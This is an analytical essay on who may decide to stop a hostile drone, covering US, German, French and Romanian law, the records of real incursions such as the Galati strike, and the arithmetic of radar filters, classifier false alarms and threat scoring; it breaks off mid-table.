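The memo deals with the approvals a base needs before it can use equipment: safety reviews, radio frequencies, legal reviews and permission to connect to networks. The department confirmed in a press release that existing rules on operational use still apply, including those under section 130i (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*).

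The corrected copy changes even less, and base commanders had the same powers against a quadcopter on 6 November as on 4 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the new version removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to support the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes. The new version also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

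The memo may still influence decisions indirectly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and that a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the Secretary's office. Commanders have to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system. An official who hesitates to approve a jammer near an airport, for example, now has a personal reason to approve it. These requirements are sensible if officials had been refusing out of habit, as the department evidently believes, but they also put pressure on officials who have good reasons to object.

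### Police and the Safer Skies Act

Before December 2025, only a few federal agencies could stop a drone over an American city. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take* (2026) lists the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy. Daskal (2025), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described these powers as limited in scope. HSToday's opinion article *Why America’s Cities Cannot Defend Themselves Against Drones* compares the result to a burglary that local police may only watch until another agency determines whether anyone is allowed to intervene.

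The comparison to burglars is slightly unfair, because most of the people flying drones mean no harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites* (2026) reports that the FBI intercepted at least 28 drones around two Los Angeles venues in the tournament's first week. Most often, teams on the ground went to the pilot, who was usually very surprised. Agents also took control of some drones that came close to the stadium and landed them. Law enforcement sources described the pilots cited across the country as hobbyists with no apparent wish to do harm. For pilots like these, finding the person flying the drone is a good first response, and it requires no special authority over aircraft.

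However, police can't assume that every drone pilot is a hobbyist. An FBI official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) said that his agency plans for drones carrying explosive, biological and chemical payloads, and for drones that could cause a stampede by dropping a harmless object on a crowd.

For the World Cup, the government worked around the shortage of federal staff. *Playbook or Rental?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how sixty state and local officers took a two-week FBI course and were then sworn in as temporary federal officers. Their federal authority would end when the arrangement did.

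President Trump signed the Safer Skies Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. It gives state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies their own authority to act against drones that pose a credible threat to people, critical infrastructure, prisons or large events, provided they use federally approved training and technology. The Justice and Homeland Security departments set detailed conditions in an interim rule that took effect on 1 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rule's two tiers.

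**Tier 1** allows an officer, who can qualify online, to detect, identify and track a drone and to warn its operator. *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also lists confiscation as a Tier 1 power, so an officer who finds the pilot may take the drone.

Tier 2 allows an officer to disrupt the drone, take control of it in flight, or damage or destroy it. It requires hands-on training at the FBI's national centre. An officer with only the Tier 1 certificate may not take any of these actions, even in an emergency such as a drone with a visible explosive approaching a stand while the only Tier 2 officer is away.

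Tier 2 also works better for planned events than for unexpected drones. Crowell & Moring says it requires notice to the FBI at least 30 days before the operation, a signed and legally reviewed plan at least 7 days before, and a report within 48 hours after any action against a drone. A police force can meet these requirements for a cup final, but it can't give 30 days' notice of a drone that appears unexpectedly over a power station.

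Officers must also tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on the equipment, or as soon as practicable. With only 200 seconds of warning, an officer could comply with the rule and still reach the controller after the encounter had ended. Most of the protection for passing aircraft therefore has to come from prior coordination with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. Anyone who knowingly skips the required notices or reports can be fined up to $100,000 per violation.

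#### The dispute over jamming

Police who satisfy both tiers may still face a problem with radio law. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications, and the Safer Skies Act does not explicitly exempt police from it. On 2 July, staff at the Federal Communications Commission, the radio regulator, ruled that police working within the new framework can share the federal government's immunity. They also granted nationwide permission to transmit for 180 days, which expires around the end of December 2026 unless the commission renews it.

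CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the commission to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, CTIA argues that Congress could have exempted the police but chose not to, and that the immunity covers only people acting as agents of the federal government. CTIA reads the interim rule as having police act independently. CTIA has a commercial interest in keeping jammers away from its members' networks, but its textual argument looks serious. If it succeeds, a police force could hold a valid Tier 2 certificate but have no lawful way to jam.

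Some sensors detect drones by picking up their radio signals, which raises a related problem. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* reports that the task force's answer for military systems is to register that a signal exists and discard its content. Under the interim rule, police must delete intercepted communications within 180 days unless an exception applies.

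### Germany and France

German law separates the roles of soldiers and police more strictly. In peacetime, protecting the public from a dangerous aircraft is mainly a police task, and the constitution lets the armed forces help only in narrow circumstances, such as an especially grave accident. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the defence minister to order a hijacked airliner shot down, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in 2006 because it would have treated innocent passengers as objects.

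After the ruling, the armed forces could still force an aircraft away, make it land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. These measures have little effect on a quadcopter whose pilot is five kilometres away. Germany has since amended the act so that the armed forces, when helping the police, may use weapons against an unmanned aircraft as a last resort. The amendment avoids the court's main objection because a drone has no passengers, but people on the ground still need protection from the wreckage.

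Soldiers guarding their own barracks act under a different statute, which covers the use of force by Bundeswehr guards. They can respond to a quadcopter hovering over the barracks, but if it drifts across the road to a power station, the police are responsible and the soldiers need a lawful request before they can help.

France now lets designated infrastructure operators seek the state's permission to neutralise drones near protected sites. The change, an amendment to article L. 213-2 of the internal security code, took effect in August, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). Germany and Austria are considering similar powers. Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) links the idea to officials' fear that drones could cut off power to millions of people.

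Jamming is also a legal problem in Europe. *Europas drönarproblem*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid, cites a legal consultancy's finding that most EU countries' telecoms laws still forbid it. Realtid reports that the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) leaves those laws unchanged and that a binding European framework is not expected before 2030. The Commission does want telecoms companies to be able to block a hostile drone's SIM card when a national authority asks.

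Estonia has passed measures that will allow its defence forces to check identities and, in certain circumstances, detain people or seize property, according to C-UAS Hub's *Estonia passes new measures to counter drone and hybrid threats*. Without powers like these, a patrol that follows a quadcopter to its pilot can do little until the police arrive.

### Should the local commander decide?

The argument from speed is that waiting for a higher headquarters can use up most of the time left to stop a drone. Suppose the air base detects the quadcopter at three kilometres and spends 60 seconds classifying and trying to identify it. A commander who can decide on the spot does so when the drone is 2.1 kilometres away. If a higher headquarters needs another 90 seconds to answer, the drone will by then be 750 metres away and 50 seconds from the runway. That may still be enough time to use a jammer,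 but it leaves almost none for a second attempt.

Local discretion isn't enough against a Shahed-type drone, which reaches the runway before the 60 seconds of checks are over. The base would need earlier detection, faster checks or pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance to act when stated conditions are met. In the United States, a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, governs how much of such an engagement a machine may carry out.

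The local commander also has the advantage of knowing the site, including where the fuel store is, when the school beyond the fence empties, and which contractor often forgets to file a flight plan. *Trump handed cops the power to jam drones* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, makes a related case for the police, arguing that Washington can't protect every prison and stadium from a central control room. This seems right about staffing, but people on the spot don't always know more. Ross said that patrol leaders on the southern border would most need to see on a mobile device what staff in the operations centre already see. A commander may know every building near the runway but not know that a medical helicopter is approaching from behind a hill.

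Burak Oktenli raised a different objection in 2026. He argues that the law specifies who may act, but not who makes the decision when jurisdictions meet. His contributor page on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes him as an independent researcher on human-machine authority.

Authority can overlap, as when the quadcopter is over a road between the base and a town festival. The base commander may act because the drone threatens a covered facility, and a Tier 2 police team at the festival may act because it threatens a crowd. The FAA is responsible for the aircraft passing overhead. Each has valid authority, but nobody on the scene can order the others to stop.

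The police might jam the drone just as the base is trying to take it over, triggering a fail-safe that sends it across the crowd. Or each team might assume that the other is handling the drone and let it fly on. Giving the base commander more discretion would not prevent either mistake, and may make the first more likely by encouraging the commander to act early.

The Pentagon's answer is coordination, which can work when there is time to arrange it. For example, CSIS describes the World Cup network as coordinated nationally and commanded locally. A police plan for the festival could give the base authority east of the road and the police authority west of it. At 2:10 a.m., with no festival and no plan, a one-minute phone call would use 60 of the 200 seconds, and the two sides might still disagree afterwards.

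Early in 2026, two incidents involving counter-drone lasers led to airspace closures in Texas, and lawmakers criticised the Defense Department and other agencies for failing to coordinate. Hegseth still said in November that work on the southern border had shown such lasers to be safe around civilian aircraft.

His remark accompanied a new agreement between the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice. DefenseScoop reports that under the agreement, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is necessary. This should reduce surprises like the one in Texas. But that assessment takes place before a base installs a laser, and outsiders can't check whether the agreement also settles who may fire it at a particular drone, because the departments have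 not published the text.

German law is clearer about the road outside the barracks, where the police are in charge until they ask for help, though this slows the military response. Oktenli's objection is weak inside an American base's fence, where one commander is plainly responsible. It applies mainly beyond the fence, where the December memorandum gave commanders more freedom to act but not the final say over anyone else.

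## What have people decided when real drones arrived?

People with the authority to stop a drone still have to decide when to use it. Romania has an unusually full public record of these decisions, because its parliament gave the armed forces a new power to shoot down drones during a long series of Russian incursions. Russia regularly uses drones to attack Ukrainian ports on the Danube, which forms part of the border, and some of them cross into Romania. *Câte drone au fost doborâte în România în 2026* (Ion, 2026) reports that the Romanian defence ministry recorded 54 unauthorised entries between the full-scale invasion of 2022 and 18 October 2026, 35 of them in 2026. Pilots shot down six drones over Romania in that time, all in 2026.

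### Romania before and after the law of 2025

One night in September 2024, Romanian radar operators spotted a Shahed-type drone over the Black Sea and watched it for at least half an hour. Two F-16 fighters took off at 2:25 a.m. and tracked it. According to a Romanian military website cited by the Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Post, the pilots could easily have shot it down, but the law didn't let them. They first had to identify the aircraft positively and establish that it was committing a hostile act or about to commit one. The rules also required them to try to communicate with the aircraft and fire warning shots, which makes sense only if a pilot is aboard. The drone crashed in a field near the village of Periprava and hurt nobody.

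The pilots therefore had good information but no choice, because lawmakers had already decided the response in the early 2000s, with crewed aircraft in mind. Marica (2025), in *Romania enacts law allowing military to down unauthorized drones*, describes the old restriction a little differently, saying that in peacetime the armed forces could act only against drones that threatened military facilities or entered designated training zones. That rule would not have covered a farm field.

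Parliament passed a replacement law in February 2025. Three opposition parties challenged it, the Constitutional Court unanimously rejected the challenge in March, and the interim president signed the law on 19 May. The version that the lower house adopted, Camera Deputaților's *Lege privind controlul utilizării spațiului aerian național* (2025), keeps a sequence of steps for crewed aircraft, from radio contact through interception and warning shots to destruction. That sequence does not apply to a drone that crosses the border illegally, which forces may destroy, disable or take control of. They must still weigh the level of threat and all the circumstances, give priority to protecting lives, and destroy the drone only as a last resort.

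Under the law, the head of each institution names the responsible commanders. Defence minister Ionuț Moșteanu signed the order for the armed forces on 4 July 2025. It gives the power of approval to the military commander of the operation, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *DefMin Mosteanu*. Marica's *Mission commander to decide on downing intruding military drones* reports that Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence approved matching procedures in September. Secunda TV adds that the minister decides for civil aircraft. Romania therefore moved engagement authority down to commanders who could use it within minutes, but only for military aircraft, missiles and drones.

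### Fifty minutes in September 2025

On 10 September 2025, nearly 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland, which shot down several of them. These were the first shots NATO forces had fired since Russia's invasion of Ukraine began (Ofiteru, 2025, *Romania Says Russian Drone Incursion Creates 'New Challenge' In Black Sea Region*). A missile from a Polish fighter reportedly hit a house in the village of Wyryki but injured nobody.

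Three days later Moșteanu promised on television that Romania would shoot down intruding drones as the Poles had, according to Agerpres' *Russian drones that breach Romania's airspace will be shot down* (2025). The same day, at 6:05 p.m., a Geran attack drone entered Romanian airspace. Two F-16s already on patrol nearby intercepted it. The drone circled near the Danube for about 50 minutes before leaving towards Ukraine.

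The pilots had permission to shoot. According to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Assessment of the incident produced by the penetration of a Russian drone*, they had only intermittent visual and radar contact, and when they did have direct contact, "they assessed the collateral risks and decided not to open fire".

It isn't obvious what those risks were. Ofiteru reports that the ministry also said the drone had not flown over populated areas and had posed no imminent threat. One risk may have been that a missile would come down across the river, where the Ukrainian port of Izmail lies close to the drone's path, but this is a guess.

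Moșteanu's account also changed. He first said the jets had been "very close" to shooting when the low-flying drone turned towards Ukraine (quoted by Kravchenko in *The Romanian Ministry of Defense explained why their fighters did not shoot*). A day later, after reading the mission report and talking to the lead pilot, he praised a deliberate decision not to fire. The two accounts could both be true, since the pilots may have had only a few brief chances to shoot during fifty minutes of intermittent contact and may have turned down each one until the drone was gone.

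A drone that leaves towards Ukraine may still hit somebody there. The Romanian explanations cover the risk beneath a Romanian missile, but not this risk of letting the drone go.

On 25 November another drone crossed into Romania, returned to Ukraine, then re-entered Romania and flew towards a county more than 100 kilometres inland. Romanian forces and German Eurofighters were ready to shoot it down, but the pilots held back because of the risk to people on the ground, according to Fakti's *NATO refrains from shooting down Russian drone over Romania* (2025). Moșteanu later said the drone had carried no warhead, which makes the restraint look wise, though the pilots could hardly have known this from the air.

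### Galati, 29 May 2026

The Romanian approach had its worst result in Galati, a city of more than 200,000 people on the Danube. During a night of Russian attacks across the river, two F-16s took off at 1:19 a.m. with a helicopter in support. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence said their pilots "were authorized to engage targets throughout the duration of the alert". Radar first identified the drone at 1:46, when it was still over Ukraine and 19 kilometres from the border. At about 2:00 it hit the roof of a ten-storey block of flats and exploded, injuring a mother and her 14-year-old son. According to the ministry's *Press release No. 112* (2026), investigators identified it as a Geran-2 with a warhead equivalent to about 30 kilograms of TNT.

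The defenders thus had about 14 minutes between identification and impact, but the drone spent only the last four in Romanian airspace. Brigadier General Gheorghe Maxim gave two reasons why the defenders did not shoot it down, according to European Pravda's *Romania explains why it did not shoot down Russian drone* (2026). Romanian forces may not fire in a way that affects a neighbour's airspace, so they could track the drone during the first ten minutes but not shoot at it. He also said four minutes was too short to detect, identify and engage it.

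The acting defence minister, Radu Miruță, instead said that nobody could have fired in those four minutes without the projectile doing greater damage in the city, according to *Romania didn't shoot down Russian drone to avoid causing greater damage* (2026).

If Maxim is right, the pilots may never have had a chance to fire, whereas Miruță's explanation implies that they could have fired but would have made things worse. The ministry's press releases leave out whether either pilot ever saw the drone or had it on radar, which would help to decide between the two explanations. Under either one, the pilots had permission to fire.

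Romania also owned Gepards, armoured vehicles with radar-guided anti-aircraft guns. Maxim said that in peacetime the army needs the consent of landowners and businesses to station them on private property, and that it had deployed them only where it had obtained that consent. He put their reach at between 1.5 and 6 kilometres. At that range, a gun on the wrong side of the city would have been no help. A drone flying at 63 metres per second straight over a gun would be in range for a little over three minutes if the gun could reach 6 kilometres, and for 48 seconds if it could reach 1.5.

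### The first drones shot down over Romania

On 24 July 2026, radar detected a drone at 9:39 a.m. about 20 kilometres off the coast. Two Italian Eurofighters were in the air from 9:48, but the Romanian jets did not take off until 10:56. The drone crossed much of south-eastern Romania before a Romanian F-16 shot it down at 11:02 over empty land near the village of Padina, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Drone Neutralized by Romanian Air Force Pilot in National Airspace*.

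It took 83 minutes to bring the drone down because, Maxim told reporters, a pilot had to identify the target visually, lock on with the aircraft's radar and fire only where there was no danger to people or infrastructure. He said the armed forces cared more about their safety than about when they brought the target down, as quoted in Jurnalul's *Cine a distrus drona care a survolat România?* (2026). Romanian staff were in constant contact with NATO's air operations centre in Spain. The chief of defence, General Gheorghiță Vlad, said that the decision to engage was taken within NATO's air policing mission, according to Marica's *F-16 downs drone in Romania's airspace for first time*.

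The Italians fired first, over Brăila County, and missed. Maxim could not explain why. Rennolds (2026) reports in *Romania says F-16 shot down drone over the country's airspace* that President Nicușor Dan said the Romanian pilot could fire without any risk because the area was uninhabited. That may be true of the shot that hit, but the Italian missile also had to come down, and search teams were looking for its remains as well as the drone's.

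Waiting was also risky. Pilots thought the drone was a Shahed type, but nobody could confirm whether it was armed. If it had dived into a town at 10:30, the decision to wait would have looked like a terrible mistake.

Two days later, an F-16 destroyed a drone over Romanian waters, 12 kilometres north-east of the port of Sulina, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Drone Shot Down by a Romanian Air Force F-16 Fighting Falcon Aircraft*. McNeil and Ghirda (2026) report in *Romania scrambles F-16 jets to shoot down a suspected Russian 'Shahed type'* that the jets were under NATO's operational command and that the incursion was the third in three days.

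On 16 August a Spanish F-18 shot down a drone that had entered Romania from Moldova, 17 minutes after Romanian radar detected it. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence announced that the pilot had made radar contact and received authorisation, and that the debris probably fell on uninhabited land. In its short notice, the ministry did not mention visual identification, which Maxim had called absolutely necessary three weeks earlier. The pilot may still have seen the drone, or the requirement may have been loosened.

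The jets did not always fire. On 8 September, Spanish fighters scrambled as another suspected Shahed-type drone flew through Romanian airspace, and the drone crashed in Moldova, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone violates Moldovan and Romanian airspace, crashes in Moldova*.

The fastest response came on 17 October, when two F-16s shot down two jet-powered drones over the sea. The first drone had been in Romanian airspace for two minutes and the second for five. Miruță said that statistical modelling had let the fighters wait where the drones were likely to enter, as Marica reports in *Romanian F-16s shoot down two Geran drones over Black Sea*. He put the drones' speed at about 450 kilometres per hour, so the first could have covered about 15 kilometres inside the border. A Geran-2 takes roughly four minutes to cover that distance. These pilots had half the time available at Galati,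 but they were already in position and were firing over the sea.

### Belgium, where nobody caught the drone

Romania's pilots knew that they were following a drone, which was less certain in Belgium. During the night of 1 to 2 November 2025, Belgian defence minister Theo Francken received three reports of large, high-flying drones over Kleine-Brogel, an air base that hosts American nuclear weapons. An attempt to jam them failed. A helicopter and police vehicles then followed one drone for several kilometres before losing it, according to *Belgium* (Silk, 2025).

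Officials gave the risk of falling debris as the reason for not shooting. Brussels Signal (2025) quotes a former commander of the base, Jeroen Poesen, who pointed out that towns and farmland surround it. The chase at Kleine-Brogel began above the base and continued beyond it. According to a report by the Belgian broadcaster VRT, relayed by Brussels Signal, a commander could act against a drone directly above a base, but once it moved away the matter passed to police and prosecutors.

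On 3 November the chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, announced that the army had orders to shoot down unknown drones over military bases. A news report of the announcement appears in *Belgium Drones* (2025), a thread on Metabunk, a forum whose members check unusual sightings against flight records. The report mentions no safety condition on the order. A soldier at Kleine-Brogel still had to consider the surrounding towns, so could not fire at every light that appeared overhead.

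Francken called the flights a clear mission aimed at Kleine-Brogel and said the drones had come to spy. The evidence for this was thin. The pursuers caught neither a drone nor a pilot, and the failed jamming attempt is also consistent with an ordinary aircraft mistaken for a drone.

Such mistakes happened that month. The newspaper HLN withdrew a video of a supposed drone over Brussels Airport after concluding that it showed a police helicopter. The video had come from a senior source in the security services, and HLN said that police had sent the helicopter up to intercept the drone. A later analysis of 61 European incidents by the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the website Dronewatch found no confirmation of a drone in most cases and almost no evidence of a foreign actor. There may still have been drones over Kleine-Brogel, but the people choosing a response could not assume so.

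Dutch forces did fire in similar circumstances. On 21 November, security staff at Volkel Air Base reported several drones, and air force personnel fired at them from the ground. The Dutch defence ministry said the drones left and none were recovered. There was therefore no wreckage to show what the personnel had fired at.

### The Chinese balloon of 2023

The best-known case of following a target first and shooting it down later involved a balloon. A Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023, crossed western Canada and drifted over Montana, where the United States keeps nuclear missiles. On 1 February President Joe Biden authorised the military to shoot it down as soon as they could do so without undue risk to people below. Commanders advised against shooting over land because the balloon was about 18 kilometres up and carried equipment about the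 size of a small airliner, weighing roughly a tonne.

The military tracked the balloon for three more days and took steps to limit what it could observe. On 4 February an F-22 shot it down off South Carolina, where the water was shallow enough for the navy to recover the wreckage. Critics argued that the president should have acted before the balloon crossed the country. The Pentagon later said that the balloon had not collected intelligence during the crossing. This supports the decision to wait, although the Pentagon had itself recommended waiting.

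Over the following ten days, American fighters shot down three smaller objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Criticism of the first delay probably contributed to the decisions to shoot them down, but the objects were also flying low enough to endanger airliners, which gave officials another reason to act.

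A president could make the decision because the balloon was slow. The decision stayed open for days, and each day brought the balloon closer to the sea. The drones spent two minutes over Romanian waters, which left no time to consult a head of state about each one.

### Permission and the decision to fire

| Date | Permission to fire | What lay below | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | None | Delta and farmland | No shot; crashed in a field |
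| 13 September 2025 | Yes | No populated areas, according to the ministry | No shot; left for Ukraine |
| 25 November 2025 | Apparently yes | Places where debris might hurt people | No shot; found without a warhead |
| 29 May 2026 | Yes | A city and its approaches | No shot; hit a block of flats |
| 24 July 2026 | Yes | Uninhabited land for the successful shot | One miss, then shot down |
| 26 July 2026 | Yes | Sea | Shot down |
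| 16 August 2026 | Yes | Uninhabited land | Shot down |
| 17 October 2026 | Yes | Sea | Two shot down |

Changing the law did not by itself lead to any shooting. The first drone was shot down over Romania more than a year after the law was signed, and in at least two incidents during that time the pilots had explicit permission to fire. What lay below the drone predicts the outcome better than whether the pilots had permission. All the successful shots in the table were over sea or uninhabited land. The September 2025 incident fits this pattern less well, because the ministry said that the drone had avoided populated areas and the pilots still held fire. Eight selected incidents can't establish a rule, but they fit what Maxim said about the armed forces' priorities.

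A pilot with permission to fire can still choose not to, like a crew under "weapons free", but an order removes that choice. In August 2026 Miruță ordered F-16s to fire on an explosive-laden sea drone drifting near a gas platform, according to Fakti's *Romania Came Close to a Military Clash with Russia*. On the same day a Romanian command centre asked NATO to hand command back to the national armed forces, as the 2025 law allows. Miruță chose to use force and later defended that choice in public, whereas in September 2025 the minister could say only that the pilots had been free to shoot.

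As written, the law gives pilots little power to open fire on their own. They may do so if a foreign military aircraft attacks them, or if they lose communications and the foreign aircraft ignores instructions or manoeuvres to attack. In practice their power is closer to a veto, since they can decline to fire after receiving permission. That seems sensible, because a pilot may notice a village or a road that a commander at a distant screen has missed. But when the result is bad, it also lets the pilot's superiors point out that permission had been given. A pilot with a few seconds of contact at night may not know more than the commander does, and pilots don't choose where to put the guns or how early the jets should take off.

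### Does Galati count against restraint?

The argument against restraint is that an armed drone reached a home while two pilots had permission to shoot it down. UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian outlet, listed the defences Romania already had, including 41 Gepards, and noted that drones had been straying into the country for three years. The ministry's investigators had recovered Geran-2 debris in Galati on 25 April, barely a month earlier, so a drone heading for the city was foreseeable. If pilots always wait until a drone is over empty ground, people in border towns get the least protection, because a drone can reach them before it crosses any.

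The other reading compares the impact with what a shot would probably have done. A hit over Galati would have dropped a damaged drone, possibly with its warhead intact, onto another part of the city. A miss would have added the danger of a stray missile, and in July an experienced allied crew missed a similar target in daylight. In the earlier calculation of expected harm, following a drone is worthwhile only if it passes over safer ground before it attacks. The drone at Galati never did, so waiting had little benefit. But that calculation also assumed that shooting removed the danger from the drone, and over a city a shot might only have changed where the drone exploded.

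Hindsight distorts this comparison, because everybody now knows where the drone fell. The pilots didn't. According to *Romanian president calls meeting of top defense officials after Russian drone strike* (2026), Galati was the 28th violation of Romanian airspace since 2022 and the first to injure anyone. One crude way to estimate a risk from a clean record is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to the real ones. After 27 harmless entries it gives:

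(0 + 1) / (27 + 2) = 1/29, or about 3.4 per cent

This probability is too low for a drone approaching a city, because many of the earlier drones had flown over marsh and fields. The probability for a city is still far from the certainty that the photographs of the flat suggest.

Even the drone's purpose is unclear. President Dan said Ukrainian air defences had hit it and altered its course. Miruță could not confirm this and said investigators could not tell a deliberate manoeuvre from a lost connection, according to European Pravda's *Romanian government cannot confirm their president's claims that Russian drone was downed* (2026). If investigators could not explain the final turn after examining the wreckage, the pilots could not have predicted it.

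The same caution applies to the decisions that turned out well. The drone of 13 September 2025 flew away, and the one in July reached empty land, but neither outcome proves that waiting was right. To judge the decisions fairly, we would need to know what the pilots and their commander knew at each moment, and how often a similar choice would end badly. For Galati, that would require the jets' positions, radar contacts and the drone's exact path during the final four minutes.

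On the evidence so far, Galati is a weak case for firing at a drone over a city, but a much stronger case for deciding what to do before the drone gets there. The October interception also supports deciding early, because fighters waiting at the likely crossing point had a safe shot within two minutes. At Galati, guns on the approaches or an agreement with Ukraine and Moldova about firing near the border might have created a similar chance. Landowners, ministers and neighbouring governments would have had to settle those questions weeks before a pilot had to decide whether to fire.

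## How much has the machine decided before a person looks?

Engineers and officers also make decisions in advance when they configure a counter-drone system. They choose how faint an echo must be for the radar to ignore it, what counts as a bird, which labels the software can apply, how it ranks the tracks and which response appears first on the screen. By the time the operator at the hypothetical air base looks at the screen at 2:10 a.m., the system has used those settings to filter out most of the objects in the sky and rank the rest.

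### What never reaches the screen

A radar picks up echoes from rain, insects, lorries and birds, as well as noise from its own circuits. The software discards any signal weaker than a set level, called the detection threshold. It usually opens a track only after repeated detections above that threshold, since noise rarely appears in the same place twice.

Suppose the radar starts a track only after three detections in five sweeps. Noise that crosses the threshold in 5 per cent of sweeps will meet this rule about once in 860 attempts, so the rule removes nearly all of it. A drone in the open that the radar detects in 70 per cent of sweeps has an 84 per cent chance of getting a track within the first five. If trees hide the drone so that the radar detects it in only 40 per cent of sweeps, the chance drops to 32 per cent. The drone may still get a track later, when it is closer.

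Filters for speed, height and size come next, followed by the classification software, or classifier. Each of these settings is defensible. If 1,000 tracks passed the early filters during an eight-hour shift, an operator who looked at all of them would have 29 seconds for each and no time for anything else.

But when a filter removes an object, no person has decided to let that object go. The filter applies a rule about slow objects that somebody chose, perhaps years ago in a factory. Its errors aren't random either, because an attacker can learn to fly a drone low and slowly, like a bird.

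Investigators may later find a discarded track in the system's log, but an echo below the detection threshold may leave no record. Dominicus wanted the next generation of systems to pass contacts from radar to camera automatically. This reduces the number of staff needed, but it also removes a radar operator's chance to point out that a contact looks odd.

### One alarm in five

Dominicus wrote that a detection system must miss almost no drones and raise very few false alarms. Meeting both requirements is hard when hostile drones are rare.

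Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 tracks, 5 of which are hostile. It catches 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- False alarms: 0.02 × 995 = 19.9
- Share of alarms that are right: 4.75 / (4.75 + 19.9) = 0.19

So only about one alarm in five is correct. Harmless objects outnumber hostile ones 199 to 1, and a 2 per cent error rate across that many objects produces more false alarms than real ones. An operator who answers 25 alarms will find about 20 harmless objects, and may reasonably start to expect the next one to be harmless too.

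The share of alarms that are correct depends on where the equipment is used. On a front line where half of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the same classifier gives 475 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of alarms are correct. At a quiet base at home with 5 hostile drones in 100,000 tracks, about one alarm in 420 is correct. The screen could show the same red symbol in each place. A sales demonstration in which half the objects are target drones therefore gives buyers little idea of how far to trust an alarm in routine use.

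Moving the classifier's threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The table below assumes that the classifier gives each track a suspicion score, and that the scores of harmless and hostile tracks form two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the 95 and 2 per cent figures above.

| Harmless tracks flagged | Hostile drones caught | False alarms | Hostile drones missed | Alarms that are right |
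|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 99.5 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 5% | 98% | 49.8 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 2% | 95% | 19.9 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 0.5% | 87% | 5.0 | 0.65 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 1.0 | 1.36 | 79% |

Tightening the setting from 2 to 0.5 per cent spares the crew about 15 false alarms but lets through an average of 0.4 more hostile drones, or one more missed drone for every 37 false alarms avoided. The next step down avoids only six false alarms for each additional drone missed.

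Whoever moves the threshold is deciding how much worse a missed drone is than a needless check, whether or not they have worked it out. If a missed drone counts as 100 points of harm and a needless check as 1, the 2 per cent setting has the lowest total of the five, at about 45. If a missed drone counts as 1,000, the loosest setting has the lowest total, but the crew must deal with 100 false alarms. A technician who tightens the setting because the night shift is complaining has changed the base's policy on risk, probably without telling the commander.

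A second sensor reduces false alarms but can also reject real threats. Suppose a camera check keeps 95 per cent of the hostile drones that the classifier flagged and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms. The operator now sees 4.5 true alarms and 2 false ones, so about seven alarms in ten are right. But the system now misses one hostile drone in ten instead of one in twenty. This calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently, which is optimistic because a small, distant drone in fog is difficult for both.

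### How far to trust a label

After an alarm, the operator sees a label. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) assumes error rates for a simulated sensor that estimates how powerful a drone's explosive is. The sensor labels a high-power drone correctly 70 per cent of the time. In the simulated swarm, 60 per cent of the drones have low explosive power, 30 per cent medium and 10 per cent high.

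Out of every 100 drones, the sensor labels 22 as "high". Seven of those are high-power, nine are medium and six are low, so the label is right about a third of the time. One of the ten high-power drones is labelled "low" and sits at the bottom of the list with 57 less powerful ones. These error rates are simulation inputs, not measurements from a real sensor, but the same arithmetic applies to any label for something uncommon.

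The label "high" also looks the same on the screen whether the sensor's data barely favoured it over "medium" or left no doubt, unless the designer chose to show the difference.

### Scoring the threats

When there are several tracks, threat evaluation and weapon assignment software ranks them by danger and proposes a weapon for each. Palmas describes several simple rules in common use, including one that always picks the closest drone.

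A slightly better rule combines the drone's speed, heading, distance and type with the value of the site it is approaching:

score = 100 × *V* × *D* / *t*, where *t* = *d* / (*v* cos *θ*)

*V* is the site's value, from 1 to 10. *D* is a danger weight for the type of drone, from 0 to 1. The time to arrival, *t*, is the distance *d* divided by the closing speed. The closing speed is the drone's speed *v*, reduced according to the angle *θ* between its heading and a straight line to the site.

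Three tracks appear at the base:

| Track and label | Distance | Speed | Angle off | Time to arrival | Site and value | Danger weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
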